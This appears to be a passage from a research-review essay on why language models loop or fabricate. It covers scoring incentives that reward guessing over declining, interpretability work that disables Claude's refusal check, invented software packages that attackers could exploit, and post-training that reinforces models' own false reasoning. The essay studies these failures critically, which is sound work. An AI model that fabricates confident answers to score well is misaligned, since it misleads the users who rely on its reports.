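Part of this order follows from the scoring, because a repetition can't come before the answer it repeats. If the shuffled lists used for comparison kept their original labels, some of them had impossible orders, which would exaggerate the result. The formula for the test, as printed, also gives its highest score to the reverse order, presumably because of a misprint. But the scoring doesn't force correct answers to come before false ones, so that part of the finding is still informative. In one of the exceptions, a model with a billion parameters began its list of halogens with caesium and neon before naming fluorine.

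Rephrased repetition was easiest to see in longer text. Llama 3 8B began a biography of the actress Elsa Pataky with mostly correct film roles, then gave false details about her family and early career. It then listed the same films again in new sentences, and finally repeated whole passages exactly. To measure this decline, the researchers divided the number of different tokens in a text by its length. Wikipedia biographies typically scored 0.7 to 0.8, while text from the weaker models fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens.

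The models were repeating their own output. Ivgi and colleagues searched for passages copied from training data and found only matches a few tokens long, in common phrases such as a standard line of Java code. This kind of looping therefore differs from an overfitted model reciting its training text.

### How uncertainty can lead to either

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) proves a simple result that helps explain why the same uncertainty can produce either a loop or an invention. Suppose that the next step in the training text is an easy one, such as restating something, with probability p, and is otherwise the one correct step for that context. If a model can't distinguish between n candidates for the correct step, its loss is lowest when it assigns probability p to the easy step and (1 − p)/n to each candidate.

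Now apply this to a list. Suppose the easy step is to repeat an earlier item, with a probability of 30%, and the model divides the other 70% equally among the new items it finds plausible, only one of which is correct:

| Plausible new items | Probability of each | Output at temperature 0 | Output at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.5% | Repetition | 66.5% false, 30% repeated, 3.5% correct |
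| 2 | 35% | New item, correct half the time | 35% false, 30% repeated, 35% correct |
| 1 | 70% | Correct item | 30% repeated, 70% correct |

At temperature 0, a model stops looping and starts inventing answers when it narrows 20 candidates down to 2, even though it has learned more. Raising the temperature has a similar effect on a model that still has 20 candidates, because most of its probability is already on false ones. Ivgi and colleagues found that higher temperatures reduced repetition in the largest Pythia model but increased false answers.

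Pipis and colleagues tested their explanation on small transformers trained to find a route through a graph. Five paths led away from a central point, with the goal at the end of one. The training routes took the correct path 70% of the time and otherwise went back to the start. The models couldn't learn which path was correct, so by the formula each path should get a probability of about 14%, less than the 30% for going back. At low temperatures, the models did keep returning to the start.

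Larger models also looped less on mathematics competition problems. At low temperature, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, compared with 37% for a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. Another 1.5-billion-parameter model looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones. The researchers studied loops in reasoning and didn't look at invented facts.

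### Perhaps small models can't invent well enough

Alternatively, small models may repeat themselves because they lack the skill to write a believable falsehood. In the first version of their paper, Ivgi and colleagues remark that writing one is "not an easy feat" and that the ability develops late in humans. A model with 70 million parameters might repeat a manga title because it can't make up another plausible one.

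Skill can't explain why a single model switches between inventing and looping. The model that listed the planets gave five plausible wrong answers and then began to loop, and a model doesn't become less skilled when it moves from an easy problem to a hard one. Raising the temperature also turned repetitions into inventions without making the model more skilled. But the experiments that raised the temperature step by step used models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the smallest ones.

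Small models can also invent answers. When asked for 25 cardinal directions, the one-billion-parameter Pythia model gave the four real ones, added "Up", "Down", "Left" and "Right", and then looped through those. The 44-million-parameter transformer trained on invented biographies assigned people to plausible but wrong universities. But its training data was one narrow kind of text, while Pythia's covered much of the web.

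The uncertainty explanation is hard to disprove because Ivgi and colleagues didn't measure uncertainty. They treat a wrong answer as evidence of it, and add that the output probabilities may not reflect it, since a model can become very sure of the next token once it starts repeating itself. A better test would be to block repetitions and see what the smallest models write instead. If they produced believable titles, lack of skill couldn't be the reason they loop. Until someone tries this, uncertainty is the better explanation for shifts within a model, but skill may account for some of the difference between the smallest and largest models.

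### Overfitting that reduces repetition

Overfitting a pretrained model to a tiny data set can make it repeat itself less, although one might expect the reverse. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained four pretrained language models for 20 epochs each on the same 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long, until the training loss was close to zero. They call this hyperfitting. The models became much worse at predicting held-out text, as overfitted models do, but they repeated themselves far less at temperature 0.

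Paid readers compared the models' writing with real text. They saw the opening of a Wikipedia article, a news report or a story, followed by the original continuation and a model's continuation in random order. The table shows how often they judged the model's version at least as good, for the longer of two lengths tested:

| Model | Before hyperfitting | After | After, with copying blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
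| TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) | 4.9% | 34.3% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek (7 billion) | 17.1% | 45.2% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 25.6% | 42.9% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 34.4% | 52.4% | not reported |

To block copying, a program checked whether the last five tokens appeared in sequence in the 2,000 passages. If they did, it prevented the model from continuing that passage. The ratings hardly changed, so the models' good ratings didn't come from reciting good fiction. Even without the block, fewer than 2% of outputs shared more than ten consecutive tokens with the training passages, although the longest match was 40 tokens.

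Readers judged continuations from one version of Llama, hyperfitted on news, at least as good as the real Wikipedia text 77% of the time. The model had only the first 32 tokens of each article, so it had to recall or invent the rest. Nobody checked whether the continuations were true, so the ratings don't show which it did. Carlsson and colleagues also gave hyperfitted models a multiple-choice knowledge test, but such a test can't measure how often a model writes something false.

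Hyperfitting gives some reason to worry about false statements. On unseen text, it raised the average probability of the smaller Llama's first choice from 48% to 74%, and the probability was often just as high when that choice was wrong. Training on the same passages in a different order changed about 30% of the model's first choices. If one of those choices is a name or a date, the order of the training data could determine which claim the model makes with near certainty.

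Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Temperature*, investigated why hyperfitting reduces looping. In their experiment with TinyLlama, hyperfitting cut the rate of repeated token pairs from 59% to 14%. Lowering the original model's temperature until its predictions were equally concentrated left the rate at 60%, so greater confidence did not explain the drop. Hyperfitting changed the top-ranked token in 43% of cases. In a separate sample, about 13% of the chosen tokens had ranked below tenth in the original model. Such unlikely words can improve a story, but they may introduce factual errors into a biography, such as the wrong city. In the Pythia models, less looping went with more invention. The same may be true of hyperfitted models, but neither team measured this.

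Repetition in the training data therefore need not lead to repetition in the output. A network trained from scratch on 2,000 passages would output little except those passages and mixtures of them. Hyperfitted models had already learned from a vast amount of other text, and the extra training mainly seems to have changed which of many possible continuations they ranked first. Even when TinyLlama was trained on only 16 passages, with the number of training steps held constant (about 2,500 epochs), its output stayed much more varied than the original model's.

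### One hundred and fifty answers to the same question

Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* that many errors occur because the model has the right information but doesn't reliably retrieve it. This differs from the explanation given so far for both loops and inventions, which is that the model lacks the information to predict what comes next. The "small" models in their study have 7 to 32 billion parameters, far more than any toy model.

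The researchers asked ten pretrained models about 100 recurring events, once for 2020 and once for 2022, and collected 150 answers to each question from every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the answers as correct, false or uncertain, and its labels matched human labels in 88% of the 1,000 cases that people reviewed. The researchers then converted each answer into a list of 384 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings had similar lists.

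Correct answers to a question tended to lie closer to one another than false answers did, but the two groups overlapped heavily. On average, a correct and a false answer were only 1.13 times as far apart as two answers of the same kind. The researchers then used the labels to find the direction that best separated the groups for each question and model, which raised this ratio to 7.26. Some increase was inevitable because they chose the direction for that purpose. Answers that weren't used to find the direction provide a fairer test, and on those the method agreed with Claude's labels 87% of the time. It did nearly as well with only 30 to 50 labelled answers per question, and it worked no better on larger models.

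The method could be useful for sorting large numbers of answers, but it is weak evidence about why models make errors. Ricco and colleagues kept only questions that a model had answered correctly several times, reasoning that it must then know the answers. This leaves out the questions the model is most likely to lack knowledge about, so the experiment can't show how many errors come from each cause.

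A few correct answers out of 150 don't prove knowledge either. A model guessing among 20 equally likely names would be right seven or eight times. The word-pair model similarly gives Ben's city sometimes, without having any link between Ben and the city. Guessing would also produce the same geometry, since the correct answers to a question all state the same fact while the false ones can differ from each other.

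If a model knows a fact, it should give the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, and it should usually give the right answer at temperature 0 too. The largest Knowledge Graph model met this standard in most of the cases where it erred at temperature 1.

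## Large assistants asked about things they do not know

None of the toy models that wrote biographies, film facts or triples could decline a question, because their training text contained no refusals. Large assistants can, and developers try to teach them to abstain during post-training. This second stage of training comes after a model has learned to predict ordinary text, and in it the model learns from sample conversations and from scores on its own answers.

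How well this works varies widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in law, health, software engineering and other subjects. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or refused to answer. In November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in late October, gives rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

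GPT-6.2 Astra did not get 59% of the questions wrong. To find the share of all questions that a model answered falsely, we multiply its rate by the share it failed to answer correctly:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct answers | False answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | over 65% | at most 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% |
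| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% |

The accuracy of Opus 5.5 is calculated from its net score of 48, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The limits in GPT-6.2 Astra's row are based on its ranking above Opus in accuracy.

By this measure, any toy model that can't abstain has a hallucination rate of 100%. That includes the largest Knowledge Graph model, which gave false answers to only about 5% of questions about its training data. A model that declines every question has a rate of 0%. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, which is tiny for a current assistant.

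A model's hallucination rate can change a great deal while its knowledge stays about the same. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers to 92% of the questions it missed and declined or partly answered the rest, so it behaved much like a toy model. For GPT-6 Astra the rate fell to 51%, with no loss of accuracy. The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra.

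Artificial Analysis describes the rate as a model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know the answer. Some wrong answers are probably not guesses, since a model may have memorised a false or outdated statement, as with Dev's move from Cairo to Giza.

### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why hallucination persists after post-training. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so even a random guess at a birthday scores an average of 1/365 of a point, while declining to answer scores nothing.

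Declining becomes worthwhile only if wrong answers cost something. Suppose the penalty is t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than the confidence threshold t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% requires 3 points, and 90% requires 9. The net score in AA-Omniscience takes off one point for each wrong answer, so it still rewards a guess that is more likely to be right than wrong.

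Two models might each be able to answer 60 out of 100 questions without guessing. The first declines to answer the other 40, while the second guesses on all 40 and gets four right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that declines | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 3 | 60 | −44 |
| 9 | 60 | −260 |

Under the usual scoring, a model that guesses when unsure scores higher than one that declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues say that adding a few special hallucination tests won't help much while most of the well-known benchmarks still reward guessing, so they want those benchmarks to change their scoring. Artificial Analysis (2025) made much the same argument when it launched its test, but added that in tasks such as writing new software, a failed attempt can still be useful. The right penalty for a wrong answer therefore depends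 on how much it harms the user.

The argument explains only why post-training doesn't remove fabrication. Nobody graded the word-pair model, yet 75% of its sentences about Ana and the others were false. Kalai and colleagues separately explain how fabrication arises before post-training, using the bound based on facts that appear only once in the training data.

It is also hard to tell how much of the problem comes from grading. All the big developers compete on the same leaderboards, yet their models' rates run from 4% to 59%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest overall score in Artificial Analysis's index in October with a rate of only 11%, so a developer can evidently do well without much guessing. But AA-Omniscience is one of the nine tests in that index, so Carbon's success may be partly due to the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend. To find out, someone would have to post-train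 the same model twice, with and without a penalty, and compare the results.

A more serious problem is that a penalty helps only if the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. In Guo and Li's theory of limited memory, the model is as confident in some falsehoods as it is in facts. If assistants store rare facts this way, better scoring could make them decline more often, but they would decline many questions they could have answered.

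Asking a model to answer only if it knows doesn't work reliably either. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and told it to give the number only if it knew. In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1.

### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

An assistant that has learned to decline questions needs some internal mechanism that determines when it does so. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial assistant made by Anthropic. They built a more readable substitute for part of the network from 30 million features, many of which respond to a concept people can name, such as Texas or a rhyme for "grab it". They traced how the features influenced one another on a given question, then changed those features in the real model to see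 whether its output changed as expected.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude that is active by default and produces a "can't answer" response. When someone asks about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features that respond to well-known names suppress this circuit, and Claude answers. The circuit stays active for "Michael Batkin", a name Claude doesn't know, so Claude declines to answer.

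The researchers then switched on the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, or suppressed those that respond to unknown names. Either change made Claude answer fairly consistently that he plays chess.

This is very close to what happened with Eve, when the small model gave her a city although she wasn't in the four-sentence corpus. Claude would also answer a question about an unfamiliar person, but it has an additional check that usually prevents this.

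The check can fail without any interference. According to Anthropic, this may happen when the model recognises a name but has stored nothing else about the person. The familiar name suppresses the refusal, and the model makes up a plausible answer. Familiarity with a name is a poor guide to whether the model has stored a particular fact about the person. Adam Kalai's birthday might be an example, since his name is on many research papers and his birthday presumably isn't, but nobody has traced what happened inside DeepSeek-V3.

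Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are the successes. The best evidence that the check exists comes from the experiments in which they changed the real model, but those experiments don't show how many of Claude's fabrications happen because the check fails.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found a similar signal in Google's Gemma 2. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal state down into features, and found some that track whether the model recognises an athlete or a film. Adjusting these features could make the chat version refuse questions about famous names or invent details about unknown ones. The features were found using the base version, which had not been through chat training, so post-training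 seems to have connected refusals to a familiarity signal that was already there. The small transformer trained on invented biographies also had the beginnings of such a signal, since it was less confident about people it had not trained on, but it had no refusal behaviour to connect the signal to.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (November 2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, answers by default and declines only as an exception, unlike assistants that decline by default. All 147 refusals in the paper's data were about events after the model's training data ended, so the date apparently triggered them rather than an unfamiliar name. Among 32,768 candidate features, the analysis found a group associated with refusal but none that marked an invented answer.

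The paper suggests that post-training determines which response is the default. This fits the results from Kang and colleagues' Llama 2 models, whose "blind guess" also depended on the answers they had been trained on.

### Software packages that do not exist

A check based on familiarity should have trouble with invented names that look like real ones. Dasu, Kundu and Tan tested something like this in *Refusing the Impossible* (September 2026). They gave 270 impossible programming requests to 17 open-weight models with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Some requests asked for an algorithm that would break a mathematical limit or for code that met contradictory requirements. Others named a nonexistent package (ready-made software that programmers download).

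The models produced code with no basis in reality in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. Larger models did better, but much more so on one kind of request than on the other:

| Request | Fabrication, models up to 7 billion parameters | Fabrication, models of 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible algorithms and contradictory requirements | 84% | 32% |
| Packages and features that don't exist | 88% | 61% |

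One request was for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", an invented package. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, supplied an installation command, examples, configuration options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real. Another model attributed an invented package to Microsoft. These errors are dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under an invented name, and programmers who follow the model's advice then install it.

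The distinction between rules and arbitrary facts explains the table well. A model can work out that an algorithm is impossible from general principles, which appear in many textbooks and which larger models learn better. No principle rules out a package called "dotenv-vault-lite". Like "karia", the name looks plausible, and only a list could show whether it is real. To reject it, a model must have stored the names of real packages so thoroughly that a name's absence is evidence that the package doesn't exist. Text that lists packages nobody has made is also very rare, so training provides few examples of names to reject.

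The models handled a misspelled package name correctly 86% of the time, but fabricated 94% of the time when a fictional name was spelled like a real one. The 86% may include cases where the model never noticed the misspelling, because Dasu and colleagues counted a response as correct if it used the real package under its proper name.

None of the refusals were due to excessive caution. The researchers also gave each model 91 similar requests that it could fulfil, and only one of the 1,547 responses was a mistaken refusal. The models could therefore have declined far more often before their refusals became a nuisance.

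A response counted as a hallucination even if it warned that the package might not exist before writing the code, though about two-thirds of the hallucinations carried no warning. The comparison by size also mixes models from different developers, and the versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters had the same overall rate. Some of the improvement in the table may therefore come from differences in training rather than size.

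### Constellations and chief executives

Whether a model declines to answer also depends on the kind of fact requested. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* compares 15 relations, such as the country a landmark is in or the head of a company, using 200 questions about invented subjects for each relation.

For some relations, one formula turns the list of numbers that represents a subject into roughly the list for the right answer. The formula multiplies the subject's numbers by a table of weights and adds a constant. The researchers fitted it on three-quarters of a set of real examples and tested it on the rest, measuring how much closer its output was to the correct answer than the subject's own numbers were. In the examples they list, landmarks and their countries scored 0.94, stars and their constellations 0.92, and companies and their chief executives 0.62.

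The formula works on any subject, real or not. Given "Tedoso Hall", an invented landmark, it produces a result in the region of countries, and a model answered "United States". No such formula works well for chief executives, which may make the model more likely to refuse. Across the 15 relations, the fabrication rate rose with the formula's score in all four main models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The correlations were between 0.58 and 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

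The shortcut also helps with real subjects. Models answered questions about them more accurately on relations where the formula worked well, and their wrong answers on those relations were more often of the right kind. Nichani and colleagues' toy model learned to answer with some capital before it could give the right one for France. A large model seems to keep this ability and use it when it has nothing more specific.

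The pattern also appeared in a base version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, at a correlation of 0.81, so post-training can't be its source. In a 123-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.58.

Another possible explanation is that models guess more readily when there are few options. A question about a country has only a couple of hundred possible answers, a few of them very common, while almost anyone could be the head of an invented company. The researchers' controls suggest that the formula's score adds something beyond this, but they say they can't fully separate the two. They also didn't test whether altering the models' internal states changed the answers, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Claude.

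### A one-layer network that tells true from false

Large models' internal states also differ between true and false statements, and a simple classifier can often detect the difference. Karpathy said that microgpt and ChatGPT have "no concept of truth", but Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues showed in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that a network with a single attention layer can develop something like a concept of truth if doing so helps it predict its training text.

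Each of their training examples has two statements, such as "Ana Rome Ben Oslo". Usually both are true, but in the remaining examples both places are random. A model that can tell whether the first statement is true can predict the second one better, because Oslo is unlikely to follow "Ben" after "Ana Lima". Real text has a weaker version of this pattern. In a collection of news articles, about 2% of the event mentions that the researchers kept were labelled as definitely false, and two false mentions appeared in the same article about twice as often as they would by chance.

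In the main experiment, 99% of the examples were true. The network memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches. At that stage it gave the correct place for Ben a probability of nearly 1, even after a false statement about Ana. After about 7,500 batches, its internal states for true and false statements separated quite suddenly, and its confidence about Ben began to depend on whether the statement about Ana was true.

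The researchers worked out how this happens in a simplified version. When the network processes "Ana", it adds its stored answer, Rome, to its internal state. When it processes the place in the text, it subtracts that place. If the place is Rome, the two mostly cancel, but if it is Lima, both stay and leave a larger remainder. The network then divides the whole state by its size, a routine step called normalisation. After a true statement, it divides by a smaller number, so its prediction about Ben is stronger.

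Recognising false examples helps little when nearly all the text is true. With very many possible places, it saves an average of about 0.08 bits per prediction if 99% of examples are true, and a full bit if half are. Memorising which of 512 attributes belongs to a subject saves up to 9 bits, which may be why models learn to do this before they learn to recognise false examples.

None of this would help with Eve, because the network compares a statement in front of it with a fact it has stored, and it has stored nothing about her. A falsehood would also count as true if the training text repeated it often enough. The network doesn't use the signal to avoid falsehoods either. After a false statement, it lowers the probability of the correct answer, because in its training text one false statement was always followed by another random one.

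Most of the other toy models had no opportunity to develop such a signal, because their training text contained only true statements. Ravfogel and colleagues also tried training on only true statements, and the separation still appeared in their simplified network. But when they let the network learn where to direct its attention, it soon learned to ignore the first statement, which gave no useful information about the second.

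### Learning from its own inventions

Post-training can also add false beliefs. In one common method, a model makes several attempts at a question, writing out its reasoning each time. A program scores only the final answers, and training makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely. If one attempt in eight gets the right answer by luck, only that one scores above average, while a refusal scores no better than a wrong answer. The incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe could shape a model's parameters in this way.

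The reward also applies to everything the model wrote before the answer. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, give the example of a model whose reasoning places Mount Everest in Arizona, then corrects the error and reaches the right final answer. Training makes the whole text more likely, including the false claim about Arizona.

They trained six open models on about 3,600 questions from each of two data sets, one about particular stories and articles and the other about general trivia. They collected false statements from the reasoning in attempts that had correct final answers, and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false statement as one of four options. They then compared how often a model chose the false statement before and after the training step that had rewarded it.

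Models chose their own rewarded falsehoods 4.83 percentage points more often on average. The increase was only 0.17 points for their false statements about questions outside the training set, so the cause was almost certainly the reward rather than further training in general. The models also became 7.23% less likely to abstain on the rewarded falsehoods. The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, where few attempts had succeeded.

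The model retained statements it later retracted about as firmly as those it did not retract, with an average difference of 0.08 points. This fits how such training works, since it makes each word more likely after the words before it, whatever the model writes later.

An increase of 4.83 points means that, for roughly one false statement in 20, a model picked the falsehood when it otherwise wouldn't have. These cases may still accumulate, because between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false statement. Atmakuru and Goyal caution that choosing a falsehood from a list is not the same as producing it unprompted. But when the models were simply asked the question, the probability they gave to the false statements also rose sharply after the reward.

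A penalty for wrong answers wouldn't prevent this, because the final answers were right. This case also complicates the idea that a fabrication has no basis in the training text. Once a model has trained on its own claim about Mount Everest, the claim is part of that text, and only checking it against the facts shows that it is false. The translation models that trained on another model's output raised a similar worry, but their errors came from a different model.

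### A difference in kind?

Kalai and colleagues give the best argument that toy models and assistants fabricate for the same reason. They prove that a model will make errors about arbitrary facts even if it fits its data well, and the proof doesn't depend on the model's size, its design, or whether it predicts one word at a time. Post-training may teach a model to decline to answer, but that doesn't supply a birthday it has never come across. Claude's behaviour supports this view. With its check disabled, it invented a pastime for Michael Batkin, much as a toy model invents a university for a person it doesn't know.

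The opposing argument is that when an assistant gives a false answer, we have to explain both why it lacked the right answer, as with a toy model, and why it didn't decline. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra differed by 41 points in how often they guessed, with no loss of accuracy. Neither the number of facts that appear once in the training text nor the number of bits a model can store would predict that difference. On this view, studying a model that can't decline tells us little about the errors of one that can.

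The second argument is right about what toy experiments have left out, but it doesn't show that small and large models differ in kind. By default, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model answers and Claude declines, apparently because of how their developers trained them. Even a one-layer network can learn to track whether a statement is true. If what's missing is training in when to decline, researchers could give a toy model that training.

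The biography model would be well suited to this test. Researchers could teach it to answer "I don't know" about some strangers, and include a second group of people whose names appear often in the training text but whose birthplaces never do. If the model declined questions about new strangers but invented birthplaces for the second group, it would reproduce the failure that Anthropic found in Claude, and researchers could inspect its entire training text. If it declined questions about both groups, the explanation based on familiar names would be incomplete.
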